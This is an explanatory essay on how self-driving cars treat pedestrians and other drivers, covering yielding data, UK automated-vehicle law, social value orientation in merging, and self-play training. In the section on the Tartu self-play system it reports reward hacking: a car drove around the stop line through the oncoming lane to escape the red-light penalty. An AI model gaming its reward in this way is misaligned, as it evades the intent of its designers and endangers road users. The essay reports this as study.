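The imitation may have been fairly accurate. Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* gives the road's speed limit as 35 mph. In the data behind *Large Language Models for Pedestrian Safety* (2025), human drivers at crossings without signals yielded 25% of the time on 35 mph roads and 44% on 30 mph roads. They also copied one another, with 75% yielding when an oncoming driver had yielded, compared with 3% when the oncoming driver had not.

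The comparison is rough. If Fowler's two figures describe the same week, he made around 20 attempts, and a sample that small is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 50%. The figures also come from one pedestrian at one crosswalk, where human drivers may be better or worse than average. But even if Waymos stop as often as human drivers, that wouldn't excuse their failures to stop, because the law requires both to stop.

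Waymo's crash record is much better than these figures might suggest. Waymo's *New Study* (2025) announced a peer-reviewed paper on how its cars affect pedestrians and cyclists. Fakti's *Waymo claims its autonomous taxis are involved in 95% fewer serious accidents* reports the company's latest figure, 93% fewer collisions with pedestrians than human drivers would have had. This figure is compatible with Fowler's experience, because crash statistics don't count pedestrians who lose their turn to cross and wait unhurt on the median.

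So far, the cars that pedestrians meet don't behave like the car in Millard-Ball's argument. Anyone who has watched Waymos pass a crosswalk, as Fowler did, would put the chance that a car won't stop far above 1/1,000, and would be sensible to wait.

### The British question about edging through a crowd

In 2018, before driverless cars were in general use in Britain, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on legal reform, began a consultation on automated vehicles. The Law Commission announced it by asking, for example, whether such cars should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge through pedestrians. According to Highways Magazine's *Driverless car consultation sparks debate*, the Commissions wanted to use these cases to explore when a car should depart from the rules.

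The full question was whether a car might ever edge forward "so that a pedestrian who does not move faces some chance of being injured". Of the 125 respondents who addressed it, about 60 were strongly against and about 30 argued in favour, mostly with conditions. One called it a "crazy question". The transport charity Sustrans thought the proposal showed how much cars dominate British policy. Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, expected that cars would need to edge forward in most city centres because of how people already behave there.

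These numbers don't measure public opinion, since people chose whether to reply. The proposal as worded also included a chance of injury, so anyone who would accept a car that creeps forward but always stops before contact could reasonably have said no. One respondent, Apollo Vehicle Safety, distinguished edging forward to encourage people to give way from deliberately making contact, which it thought unlikely ever to be acceptable. Another, the Freight Transport Association, would have allowed edging among people who were moving, but not towards anyone standing still.

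The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 doesn't settle the matter directly, but it requires the government to write a statement of safety principles designed to make authorised cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer overall. The Department for Transport published the draft in its June 2026 consultation, *Automated vehicles*. The department considers "careful and competent" a higher standard than that of the average driver, who may be tired or distracted. When an earlier government proposed a similar standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a more ambitious one.

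Under the draft's ten principles, cars should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, behave predictably, and avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. They should also interact safely with the people most at risk, which includes being considerate around pedestrians, children and disabled people. A programmed chance of injuring someone who can't move away would be very hard to reconcile with these principles. A car that edges forward slowly and always stops in time might satisfy them, because a careful human driver does the same outside a football ground.

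Another of the principles is that any human drivers a car is compared to, or whose data it learns from, should be representative of unimpaired, attentive drivers who follow traffic rules. A developer therefore couldn't defend a low rate of stopping at Fowler's crosswalk by pointing out that most people don't stop either. But the draft sets no numerical targets, so regulators will have to decide how many failures to stop are too many.

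The lawyers Clinch and Chamberlayne want firmer language. They argue in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that "be considerate around" appears weaker than the standard the Act intends. The industry group techUK supports the draft in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, but asks the government to apply the principles flexibly and in context.

The consultation has closed, and the department is analysing the responses. Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect. The Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date for the full regulatory framework. Wayve and Uber have been carrying passengers in London since 3 September 2026, with a safety driver ready to intervene, according to Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?*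 (2026). For now, the safety driver can decide whether one of these cars keeps moving when it meets a crowd.

### Priority, signals, barriers or edging

Strict priority for pedestrians is the simplest remedy and fits the law at marked crosswalks. On quiet streets, it delays a car by only a second or two. In a busy centre, it could make car travel very slow, but a city that wants fewer cars there may see this as an advantage, as Millard-Ball's first prediction suggests. However, strict priority also delays buses and delivery vans, whose passengers and customers may have no alternative.

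Signals divide the time more evenly. At the busy crossing where a car waits an average of 142 seconds, a signal that gives cars and pedestrians 30 seconds each would cut the wait to about 7.5 seconds, as long as no queue has built up. Pedestrians, who had not been waiting at all, would also wait 7.5 seconds on average. But a signal works only if people obey it. Pedestrians can still cross against the light in front of a car that always stops, and keep it waiting as they did before.

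Several respondents to the British consultation wanted to use the criminal law to deal with this. Transport Systems Catapult, a government-backed technology centre, suggested offences like those against jaywalking in the US, with data from the cars' sensors as evidence. In the crosswalk game, a fine equivalent to a delay of 100 would deter people if more than one offender in a hundred had to pay it. Nobody would be in physical danger, but the cars on a road would monitor everyone who crossed it. Sustrans opposed any law that stopped people crossing where they wish. An association of rights-of-way managers pointed out that most rural roads have no footway, so people have to walk in the road.

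Barriers prevent pedestrians from stepping into the road, but they inconvenience everyone on foot. If the nearest gap in a railing is 100 metres away, someone going to the shop opposite has to walk an extra 200 metres, which takes about 143 seconds at an ordinary pace. That may be reasonable beside a fast main road, but on a shopping street it would delay large numbers of people for the benefit of a few in cars. Self-driving cars could instead be routed around places with large crowds, as the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers suggested. A fleet operator could do this for all its cars at once.

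Edging forward a little makes most sense where none of these remedies is available, such as on a street full of people leaving a concert. The car would need to have the right of way, sound a warning and stay slow enough to stop before touching anyone. At 1 metre per second, a car that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² stops within about 33 centimetres. It should not advance on anyone who is standing still, because that person may be unable to see it or to move. Regular passers-by will learn that the car always stops, and some will ignore it. But most people dislike having a car that close and will probably step aside, which may let the car through.

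## Letting another car merge: weighing other drivers' interests

Cars already on a freeway usually have the right of way over a driver merging from a ramp. A self-driving car in the nearest lane can hold its speed, leaving her to look for another gap, or slow down to let her in. The law rarely requires it to slow down, so the outcome depends on how much weight the car's objective function gives to her time. To express this weight, engineers have borrowed a concept that psychologists use to describe how people divide rewards between themselves and others.

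### Selfishness as an angle

Social value orientation is an angle, φ, that states how much weight an agent gives to another's outcome relative to its own. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

U = cos(φ) × own outcome + sin(φ) × other's outcome

At 0° the cosine is 1 and the sine is 0, so only the agent's own outcome counts. At 45° both outcomes count equally, and at 90° only the other's does. With a negative angle, the agent benefits from the other's loss.

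Suppose that letting the other driver in delays the car by 2 seconds and saves her 5. Holding speed changes neither time, so it scores 0. Yielding scores −2 cos φ + 5 sin φ, which is above 0 when tan φ exceeds 0.4, that is, when φ is above about 22°.

| Angle | Usual name | Score for yielding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −45° | Competitive | −4.9 | Hold speed |
| 0° | Egoistic | −2.0 | Hold speed |
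| 15° | | −0.6 | Hold speed |
| 30° | | 0.8 | Yield |
| 45° | Prosocial | 2.1 | Yield |
| 90° | Altruistic | 5.0 | Yield |

Below 90°, tan φ is equivalent to the politeness factor in the lane-changing rule described earlier, so an angle of 22° corresponds to a factor of 0.4. A larger angle isn't always better, because at 90° the car would wait an hour to save someone else a second.

### Reading the angle from someone's driving

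The method of estimating a driver's angle from her movements comes from Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*. They cite psychological studies in which about half of people are prosocial and about 40% individualistic. A car that assumes everyone is selfish will therefore often be wrong, but it can't question other drivers about their preferences, so it has to estimate them from how they drive.

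Schwarting and colleagues first used recordings of human drivers to estimate what drivers value, such as progress, comfort and distance from other cars. For each possible angle, their software predicts the path a driver with those values would take. The most likely angle is the one whose predicted path is closest to the driver's actual path. The software then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no driver could do better by changing only their own. The equilibrium gives the car its own manoeuvre and a forecast of what the other drivers will do. The software repeats these calculations as new observations come in.

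The researchers tested the forecasts on 92 merges by human drivers on US Highway 101. In the baseline, each car planned alone and treated the others as moving obstacles that kept to their lanes. Letting the cars respond to one another, with everyone assumed to be selfish, reduced the mean squared error in position by 5% from this baseline. Giving each driver the fixed angle that fit her best reduced it by 18%, and updating the angle during the merge by 25%. A 25% reduction in squared error corresponds to a reduction of about 13% in the typical distance between the predicted and actual positions.

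It is less clear that the angle measures a driver's character. In one merge, a driver in the through lane appeared selfish while she left no room, more prosocial when she dropped back, and selfish again when she closed the gap after the other car was in. A personality wouldn't change twice in a few seconds. The estimate may also reflect factors the model omits, such as when she noticed the other car. Merging drivers were estimated to be more competitive than drivers already in the lane, but the drivers in the lane had also merged onto the freeway at some point.

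Timing is also a problem. In a simulated merge, the estimate was unreliable until the two cars began to affect each other, near the end of the merging car's lane. By then, the merging car has little room left to change its plan.

A car can also use the method to serve its own interests more efficiently. In a simulated left turn across oncoming traffic, the car waits for two egoistic drivers to pass and turns when a third, altruistic driver slows down. The car doesn't have to wait for an empty road, but only the altruistic driver gives up time for it. Whether the car gives way to others in turn depends on its own angle, which someone must choose. Schwarting and colleagues say a prosocial angle may be desirable, but they also mention letting the user set it or making the car more competitive when it merges. A user setting would raise the same questions as Tesla's driving profiles.

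### Training cars to make room

In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) used the angle to train cars to make room for others. They simulated a highway with four self-driving cars among 20 human drivers, using standard traffic models for the humans. Another vehicle tried to join from a ramp. The self-driving cars shared what they could see but not what they planned to do, and learned by trial and error over 15,000 episodes.

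Each car's reward had three parts:

- **Its own driving:** distance and speed, minus a penalty for changes in acceleration. The formula multiplies this by cos φ.
- **Other vehicles' driving:** a similar measure for the surrounding vehicles, in which distant human drivers count for less than nearby ones. The formula multiplies this by sin φ.
- **A merge bonus:** an extra reward if the joining vehicle gets in, which the formula also multiplies by sin φ.

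The researchers trained cars with many angles and kept the one that gave the fewest crashes and failed merges. That angle lay between complete selfishness and complete selflessness. The baseline was a group of egoistic cars, with an angle of 0°.

With egoistic cars on the highway, a human-driven vehicle failed to merge in most of the 2,000 test episodes. It also failed in most episodes when the self-driving cars cared about one another but not about human drivers. When they cared about both, it failed in 12.2%. The researchers also tried making only one of the four cars considerate:

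| Considerate cars | Failed merges | Episodes with a crash | Average distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 74.4% | 74.5% | 268.5 m |
| All four | 12.2% | 12.8% | 334.4 m |

The crash rates are so close to the failure rates because vehicles in the simulation can't stop, so any car that fails to merge hits the barrier at the end of the ramp. On a real ramp, many drivers would brake and wait. The results for one considerate car and for four also differ so much partly because the researchers designed the scenario so that no car could open a space alone. At many real merges, one driver slowing down is enough.

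The merge bonus also complicates the comparison. Toghi and colleagues report that it had about ten times as much influence on training as the other terms. At an angle of 0°, the formula multiplies the bonus by zero, so the egoistic cars received nothing for letting anyone in. The experiment therefore shows that cars learn to make room when the reward for it is large, but it gives less evidence about whether a general concern for other drivers would be enough.

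Some evidence on this comes from a companion paper, *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021), which used a formula without a separate merge bonus and assumed that every human driver was selfish. When the self-driving cars had an angle of 0°, the merging vehicle typically crashed after about 220 metres or got stuck on the ramp. At 45°, it travelled about 450 metres. Some of the self-driving cars learned to slow down and hold back the traffic behind them, while others moved to the next lane. Neither paper tested the cars with real drivers, who might swerve around a slowing car.

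*Learn2Drive* (Liu, Halder and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to more ordinary driving, in which a car simply follows the vehicle ahead. It weighs the car's own energy use against the smooth progress of the human driver behind, which may also benefit the wider traffic. The angle can vary, with a larger one in dense traffic and a smaller one on an open road. The method needs neither communication with other vehicles nor several cooperating cars, but the evidence still comes from numerical experiments.

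### What 7,636 real lane changes show

Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, looked for cooperation in recordings of real traffic. They extracted 7,636 lane changes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public set of 20-second clips recorded by Waymo's cars in several US cities. In 2,239 of these lane changes, a Waymo was either the car changing lanes or the car behind it in the new lane.

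The researchers could not directly observe whether a driver meant to cooperate, so they used k-means clustering, which groups cases with similar measurements, to divide the lane-changing cars into two groups and the cars behind them into another two. For the lane-changing cars, they used ten measurements, including how long the manoeuvre took, how sharply the car crossed the line and how much speed it gained. For the cars behind, they used four measurements of speed and acceleration. They then gave the label "cooperative" to the gentler group of lane-changers and the group of following cars that slowed down more.

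| Share labelled cooperative | Waymo | Human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Car changing lanes | 69.0% | 57.9% |
| Car behind | 33.1% | 26.1% |

Labelling the car behind "cooperative" or "uncooperative" is questionable. Cars in the cooperative group slowed by an average of 5 m/s and reached a braking rate of about 3 m/s², which is fairly hard. Some of these drivers may have been making room, but others may have braked because a car cut in and forced them to. A driver who had already left a large gap had no need to brake and could end up in the uncooperative group. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that the terms are open to interpretation.

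They then used the speeds and gaps just before each lane change to estimate payoffs that would explain the labelled behaviour. By these payoffs, about 4% of events were social dilemmas for the car changing lanes and 11% for the car behind. Most of these dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas or stag hunts, and games of chicken were rare.

According to the paper's breakdown, both drivers faced a dilemma in only 33 of the 7,636 events, and none of those 33 involved a Waymo. The estimated payoffs in most lane changes therefore differ from those in symmetrical textbook games, where both players have the same temptation. One driver may have something to gain from selfishness while the other faces no difficult choice.

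These percentages could be too low, because the dataset search found only completed lane changes. It missed cases where one driver closed the gap and the other gave up, which may be the clearest examples of selfishness. The payoffs are also uncertain. The model predicted which of the four combinations of cooperative and uncooperative behaviour would occur in new cases, with an average accuracy of about 53% across the combinations.

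### Would cooperation spread?

Chung and colleagues used the estimated payoffs to simulate what might happen over many lane changes. They placed 400 vehicles on a grid, each of which always cooperated or always didn't. At every step, the vehicles played a game based on one of the recorded events with their neighbours. Each vehicle then compared its average payoff with that of a random neighbour of the same type, human-driven or self-driving, and copied the neighbour's strategy with probability

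W = 1 / (1 + e^(−(E_Y − E_X)/K))

Here E_X is the vehicle's own payoff, E_Y is the neighbour's, and K sets how random the choice is. With K at its usual value of 2, a vehicle has a 50% chance of copying a neighbour with the same payoff and about a 62% chance of copying one whose payoff is 1 point higher.

At the start, 51% of self-driving cars and 42% of human drivers cooperated. Overall cooperation grew whether self-driving cars made up 20%, 50% or 80% of the traffic. When vehicles interacted with neighbours up to three squares away, all 20 runs ended with everyone cooperating. But self-driving cars in a 20% minority changed little unless the researchers occasionally shuffled the grid to represent wider contact.

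Real drivers would find it hard to learn this way because they seldom see how well a stranger's lane changes work out and may never meet that stranger again. A company's self-driving cars don't copy their neighbours one at a time either, since an update can change the whole fleet. The recordings contained no lane changes between two self-driving cars, so the researchers assumed that such cars would treat each other as they treat human drivers. The simulation shows that cooperation can spread under these payoffs and this copying rule, but it does not predict whether cooperation will spread on real roads.

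Chung and colleagues present their study only as a demonstration of a method, because the dataset contains inaccuracies. All three also worked on a separate check of the data, *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (Zhang, Chung and colleagues, 2025), which compared Waymo's clips with the team's own helicopter video of driverless taxis in the Phoenix area, filmed in January 2023. The clips contained too few short gaps and too little abrupt braking.

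One possible reason is that Waymo smooths each vehicle's recorded path using both earlier and later frames, which can hide sudden movements. Zhang and colleagues note that differences between cities, cameras and software versions may also contribute. Smoothing would directly affect the lane-change study, which uses braking and acceleration to label cars as cooperative. The recordings date from before 2021, so the higher figures for Waymo describe its cars years before the company made them "confidently assertive".

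### Reckless drivers and hidden goals

*SocialDriveGen* (Tian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single angle doesn't distinguish recklessness from selfishness. A selfish driver cares a lot about her own safety and little about anyone else's, while a reckless driver cares little about either. Both can have an angle of 0° because the angle depends only on the ratio between the two concerns.

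Tian and colleagues, who generate simulated traffic for testing self-driving software, add a separate term for the driver's immediate goal:

R = λ × [cos(φ) × own safety and comfort + sin(φ) × other's safety and comfort] + own goal

The number λ sets how much safety and comfort matter compared with the goal. Suppose squeezing into a tight gap gains a driver 1 point for her goal but loses her 2 points for safety and comfort. At φ = 0°, a driver with λ = 1 scores −1 and stays out, while a driver with λ = 0.3 scores 0.4 and moves in. A car that recognised the difference could leave the second driver plenty of room, because she might take a gap that the first would avoid.

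The revised formula gives no weight to the other driver's goal, because Tian and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that anyone can see it. In the merge, a mistake about what the driver on the ramp needs can affect the decision more than the choice of angle does. If she would save only 1 second, the car should yield only at angles above 63°, instead of above 22°. If she would otherwise miss her exit and lose three minutes, an angle of less than 1° is enough.

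Leaving other drivers' hidden goals out of the car's calculations avoids false precision, but it also leaves out some of the best reasons for courtesy. Turn signals and a driver's position offer partial clues to those goals. Someone signalling right just before an exit probably wants to take it, and a car could reasonably give that some weight without estimating how late she is.

### When courtesy invites more demands

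Drivers, like pedestrians, can take advantage of a car that gives way readily. If ten drivers push in one after another, and each gains 5 seconds but delays the car by 2, the car loses 20 seconds. At 45° it should still let them all in, because together they gain 50 seconds, which is more than the car loses.

Merging drivers can also make their need seem greater. Yielding might save 1 second for a driver who merges early, but 20 seconds for one who races to the end of the ramp and would otherwise be stuck there, so the car is more likely to yield to the late driver. A planner that predicts pushy drivers will keep going will also tend to wait for them, as in the simulated left turn, which gives them little reason to drive differently.

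The same weakness could allow deliberate attacks. Liu and colleagues cite work by Wang on how attackers can exploit prosocial tendencies in a car's controller, and later designs that aim to limit the damage. For everyday traffic, a simpler protection is to let one vehicle in and then go, as in a zipper merge. This limits how much the car gives up and doesn't require it to judge other drivers' character. But a strict limit would sometimes leave a second driver stranded when letting her in would barely delay the car.

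### The drivers behind

As at the four-way stop, courtesy to one driver can delay the cars behind. Suppose each of them also loses 2 seconds and the formula adds up everyone else's gains and losses:

| Cars delayed behind | Combined outcome for others | Car yields at angles above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 s saved | 22° |
| 1 | 3 s saved | 34° |
| 2 | 1 s saved | 63° |
| 3 | 1 s lost | No angle up to 90° |

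With three cars behind, even a completely altruistic car should hold its speed.

Toghi and colleagues respond to this objection in their first paper, arguing that gaps between vehicles can shrink and grow, so the slowdown fades as it travels back and affects only a limited group. In their simulation, both human-driven and self-driving vehicles travelled further on average when the self-driving cars were considerate. However, that comparison may overstate the benefit of yielding. A vehicle at the simulation's set speed covers 450 metres in a full episode, and the averages in the table above are far below this, perhaps because crashes cut some episodes short. If so, preventing crashes would increase the average distance even if yielding slowed the traffic.

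Adding up other drivers' outcomes also changes the effect of the angle. At 45°, the car's own time has half the total weight when there is one other driver, but one twenty-first when there are 20, unless the formula discounts distant vehicles. A setting that seems fair on a quiet road could therefore give the car's own time almost no weight in heavy traffic. Averaging the others' outcomes would avoid this, but would reduce the weight of one driver's large gain whenever many unaffected drivers were nearby.

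### Why a prosocial car can still seem rude

A prosocial car looks less considerate when it is the one merging. Suppose moving into a gap would save it 5 seconds and delay the driver behind by 2. Taking the gap scores 5 cos φ − 2 sin φ, which is positive at any angle from 0° to about 68°. A car set to 45° will therefore push in, even though the other driver has the right of way. As with the turning queue, the score leaves out who had a claim to the place.

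Barry Brown, a professor at Stockholm University who has studied videos of Teslas in traffic, found that the company's older Autopilot system could change lanes in ways human drivers would consider rude. In one case described by the university, a Tesla cut in front of a vehicle that was already accelerating into the gap. Brown said that people like other drivers to be predictable, and that such lane changes can be dangerous as well as rude. His examples don't show how often this happened or how Tesla's current software behaves.

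The other driver in that case may have lost only a second or two, but she had shown by accelerating that she was taking the gap, and the Tesla took it from her. Giving more weight to her time might have prevented this, but only if the software had detected what she was doing. A planner could instead treat a gap that someone is already entering as a fixed constraint, like a red light, and use the angle only to choose among the remaining manoeuvres. It would need to recognise the small signals drivers use to claim a space, which Brown says they have had a hundred years to develop.

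## Cars trained in simulation against copies of themselves

Human drivers developed their signals for claiming a gap by driving among one another, and self-driving cars might develop cooperative habits in a similar way. Self-play can test this by training a driving program in simulation among copies of itself, with each copy earning points only for its own trip. Self-play has produced programs that beat the best humans at chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Two drivers at a merge can both get through or both crash, so it is less obvious what self-play will teach a driving program.

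### How self-play works

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, describe Gigaflow, a simulator they built at Apple. Training repeats these steps:

1. The simulator places up to 150 road users at random on one of eight maps, which it stretches or mirrors for variety, and gives each a destination. It runs 38,400 such worlds at once.
2. Every 0.3 seconds, each car receives the road layout, the signals and the positions and speeds of up to 20 others nearby. It does not receive their destinations.
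3. One neural network, shared by all the cars, picks one of 12 ways for each car to change its speed and direction.
4. Each car receives rewards and penalties for what happens to it.
5. The training program adjusts the network so that choices that turned out better than expected become more likely. Every car then drives with the adjusted network, so the surrounding traffic improves too.

A car earns 1 point for reaching a goal. It loses α + 0.1v points for a collision, where v is its speed in metres per second and α is between 0 and 3, so a crash at 10 m/s loses it 1 to 4 points. It loses between 0 and 1 point for running a red light. Smaller terms cover comfort, lane position and forward movement. Unlike the formulas that weigh other drivers' interests, this one has no term for other people's delay.

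Gigaflow draws most of these weights at random for each car, so some cars drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights and a few will drive against the traffic. Each car has access to its own weights but not its neighbours'. In the simulator, up to 5% of cars are also occasionally blind to other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues wanted a defensive driver that stays safe even when others don't cooperate.

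Each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 0.1%. Suppose a goal lies just past a light that will stay red for 10 seconds. Waiting reduces the goal's value from 1 to about 0.967, so a car does better to wait if the penalty for running the light is more than 0.033 points. With penalties spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 97% of cars should wait. At a two-minute red light, the goal's value would fall to 0.67, and a third of the cars should drive through. The researchers therefore capped red lights at 10 seconds in training. They also removed a small time penalty whenever a car stands still. Gigaflow's cars are patient partly because of these choices, and after training they still waited at lights that stayed red for much longer than 10 seconds.

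### What Gigaflow's cars learned

A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. In one test, an obstruction forced several freeway lanes into one. Early in training, the cars left their lanes and crashed. Later, only those on the right got through. After about 90 million km, all the cars merged reliably. They also learned to do zipper merges, handle crowded roundabouts and clear occasional gridlock.

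Even a selfish driver has reason to take turns at a zipper merge, because a car that blocks its neighbour risks a crash and may get stuck itself. Self-play is less likely to produce cooperation where a car gains by obstructing others. Training doesn't reward the network when one copy saves another copy time, so in the prisoner's dilemma at the congested junction, a car would still score more by pushing in.

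With its weights set for cautious driving, a Gigaflow car averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. Human drivers in the US average about 829,000 km between crashes reported to police, but the comparison favours the software because the simulated cars didn't have to interpret camera images and shared the road only with equally cautious copies. Gigaflow also beat specialised systems on three standard driving tests, which used other kinds of simulated traffic. Its results are weaker evidence about driving near pedestrians because, as *SHRED* (2026) points out, all of Gigaflow's road users move according to the same vehicle model, so its pedestrians move like very small cars.

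### The attempt in Tartu

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, August 2026) describes an attempt to build a similar system at the University of Tartu in Estonia. The researchers hope to use it in a real car in Tartu, so they trained it on a map of the city with 436 km of lanes. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, and the one they studied most closely trained on 57 years of driving.

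The rewards resembled Gigaflow's, but cars were deliberately not penalised for driving over a stop line. The map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and most signs in Tartu are yield signs, where a driver may carry on if nobody is coming.

On three sets of routes in CARLA, a simulator with scripted traffic, this network scored between 17 and 29 out of 100, while Gigaflow scored between 92 and 99. The researchers watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations. In 62%, the junction was empty or the car did not need to interact with anyone there. In 24%, the car yielded to another vehicle but stopped before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

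They also examined 110 red-light violations. About 84% seem to come from a difference in how violations are counted, because CARLA penalises a car that has crossed the stop line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red. In the other 16%, the car swung into the oncoming lane and drove around the end of the stop line. The training penalty applied only to crossing that line, which covered only the lane entering the junction. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the car avoids the penalty without doing what the designers wanted.

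Some cars pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming vehicle. Both braked in time but then did nothing to resolve the standoff. The other vehicle followed CARLA's script, so these cases don't show what two copies would have done. Robotaxis have also blocked one another on a street in Austin.

### When a norm emerges

These failures suggest that a car trained through self-play learns a norm when breaking it is bad for the car itself, but not when breaking it is bad only for other people or merely illegal. Sisask and colleagues also staged encounters on their map of Tartu that can be used to test this explanation.

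| Norm | Cost to the car of breaking it | What the car did | Does the explanation fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid crossing traffic | Collision penalty | No collisions in 63 encounters | Yes |
| Give way to the main road | None if the other car brakes | The side-road car gave way in 41% of the same encounters | Yes |
| Turn from the correct lane | Probably a missed waypoint | Complied in 127 of 128 cases | Probably |
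| Stop for a pedestrian waiting to cross | None while she waits | Stopped in 39% of 64 cases | Partly |
| Get out of a head-on standoff | The rest of the trip | Stayed stuck | No |

In each of the 63 encounters, the two cars would have collided if neither had slowed. One car always gave way, but the stop line didn't determine which. When the researchers hid the lines from the cars, the outcome changed in only one case. In a game of chicken, any consistent rule for who goes first will prevent a crash, so self-interest gives no special reason to follow the legal rule. But a human driver on the main road would expect the car at the stop line to wait.

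In the turning test, the car moved into the correct lane only 1 to 3 seconds before left turns. On a busy road, this could mean pushing in near the front of a queue, as the Tesla did, and nothing in the rewards discourages that.

When the car yields at crosswalks, it may be protecting itself. Simulated pedestrians also walked into the road during training, so stopping for someone at the kerb could be a precaution against a collision. When the pedestrian was already crossing, the car stopped for her in 14% of cases, passed behind her in 71% and drove across in front of her in 15%. Sisask and colleagues count the first two as yielding. Passing behind a pedestrian avoids a collision with little delay to the car, though it may alarm the pedestrian.

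The random weights give the best support for the explanation because they change the penalty for a crash without changing the network. Cars with a collision weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions between vehicles, compared with about 19% if weights made no difference. The other car's weight mattered little, so cars with high weights couldn't fully protect themselves from cars with low ones.

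But the cars sometimes behave badly even when it harms them. A standoff ruins the car's own trip, and the dangerous stop-sign violations risked a crash, which carried a heavy penalty. The car may not have had enough practice in these situations, or may have learned to rely on other vehicles making room, as its copies often did in training. Sisask and colleagues do say that their cars relied too heavily on others' cooperation. They are also puzzled that Gigaflow's cars ran so few red lights, because the two systems' rewards for traffic lights seem very similar. Gigaflow's larger network and longer training may have made the difference.

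### Among unfamiliar drivers

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (*Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, 2026) tested whether a self-play driver can cope with drivers it didn't train with. They took 1,000 difficult situations from Waymo's recordings, including merges and blocked lanes, and varied the traffic around the car. A drive scored 0 if the car caused a collision, left the road or missed its goal. Any other drive scored up to 100, depending on comfort and lane keeping. The table compares the self-play driver with a rule-based planner and a network that imitates human driving.

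| Surrounding traffic | Self-play driver | Rule-based planner | Imitating network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play cars | 59.5 | 29.1 | 33.3 |
| Cars following a simple formula | 46.7 | 24.0 | 27.7 |
| Replayed human drivers | 38.8 | 20.6 | 37.7 |

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play drivers overfit, adapting so closely to their training partners that they do worse among others. These scores only partly support that conclusion. The self-play driver's score falls by 35% between the first row and the last, but the score of the rule-based planner, which had no training partners, falls by 29%. Replayed drivers follow their recorded paths and can't brake for the car, which probably makes them harder for any driver to handle. But the imitating network does better among them than among self-play cars, so familiarity seems to matter as well.

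The self-play driver still has the highest score of the three in each kind of traffic. The researchers improved on it by letting the rule-based planner drive and using the self-play network only when every rule-based proposal failed. This combination scored 41.7 among replayed humans.

It is also unclear how much the copies themselves contribute. *DriveZero* (2026) found no consistent advantage for self-play over training a single car among other simulated traffic.

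### Half an hour of human driving

Cars trained against copies of themselves can learn conventions that work well among the copies but confuse everyone else. For instance, they might learn that the northbound car always goes first on a narrow street. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that a very small amount of human driving data is enough to steer self-play away from such conventions.

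They first trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of driving from Waymo's public recordings. They then froze it and used it as an anchor while a second network learned through self-play. The second network earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. Its training minimised

L = L_self-play + λ · D

where L_self-play is the usual self-play objective, written so that lower is better, D measures how far the network's choices differ from the anchor's, and λ sets how much that difference matters.

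Suppose that in a given situation the anchor has an 80% chance of braking and a 20% chance of carrying on. If the self-play network has a 20% chance of braking and an 80% chance of carrying on, D is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8), or about 0.83. If the network's chance of braking is 60%, D falls to about 0.09. The network can still depart from human habits, but only where this gains it enough reward.

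In tests among replayed human drivers, pure self-play cars caused a collision in 2.1% of scenarios. Adding 30 minutes of human data reduced the rate to 0.7%. More data made little difference, with rates of 0.6% for three hours and 0.8% for 30 hours. A network that relied on imitation and used 52 days of recordings caused collisions in 1.6% of scenarios. An earlier system, *SPACeR* (2025), also anchored self-play to human driving, but used a large model trained on far more data.

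The remaining crashes were also milder. The share of crashes in which the impact changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. In videos, the anchored cars kept longer gaps, avoided cutting in and yielded at junctions. They took 6.4 seconds on average to complete a drive, compared with 3.8 seconds for the pure self-play cars, partly because they drove more courteously and partly because the pure self-play cars drove very fast.

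The anchor did not improve every result. With 30 minutes of data, the cars left the road in 1.4% of scenarios, up from 0.6%. In 200 especially difficult scenarios, anchored cars still caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8%. Because replayed drivers can't change their behaviour, the tests can't show whether real drivers would take advantage of a more considerate car.

A car trained on human data can learn norms that its own rewards would never produce, such as yielding when it could safely push through. It can also learn bad habits, such as failing to stop at crosswalks, as human drivers often do. Thirty minutes of driving may not include a single stopped school bus, so rules for rare but important situations probably need to be handled separately.

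### When selfish lane choices help everyone

Some forms of cooperation require no sacrifice. In *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2025) trained self-driving cars in simulation to choose lanes purely for their own speed, in traffic that included human-driven cars. The self-driving cars didn't coordinate, but the traffic consistently settled into patterns that benefited both them and the human-driven cars, an outcome that Chen and colleagues call collective rationality.

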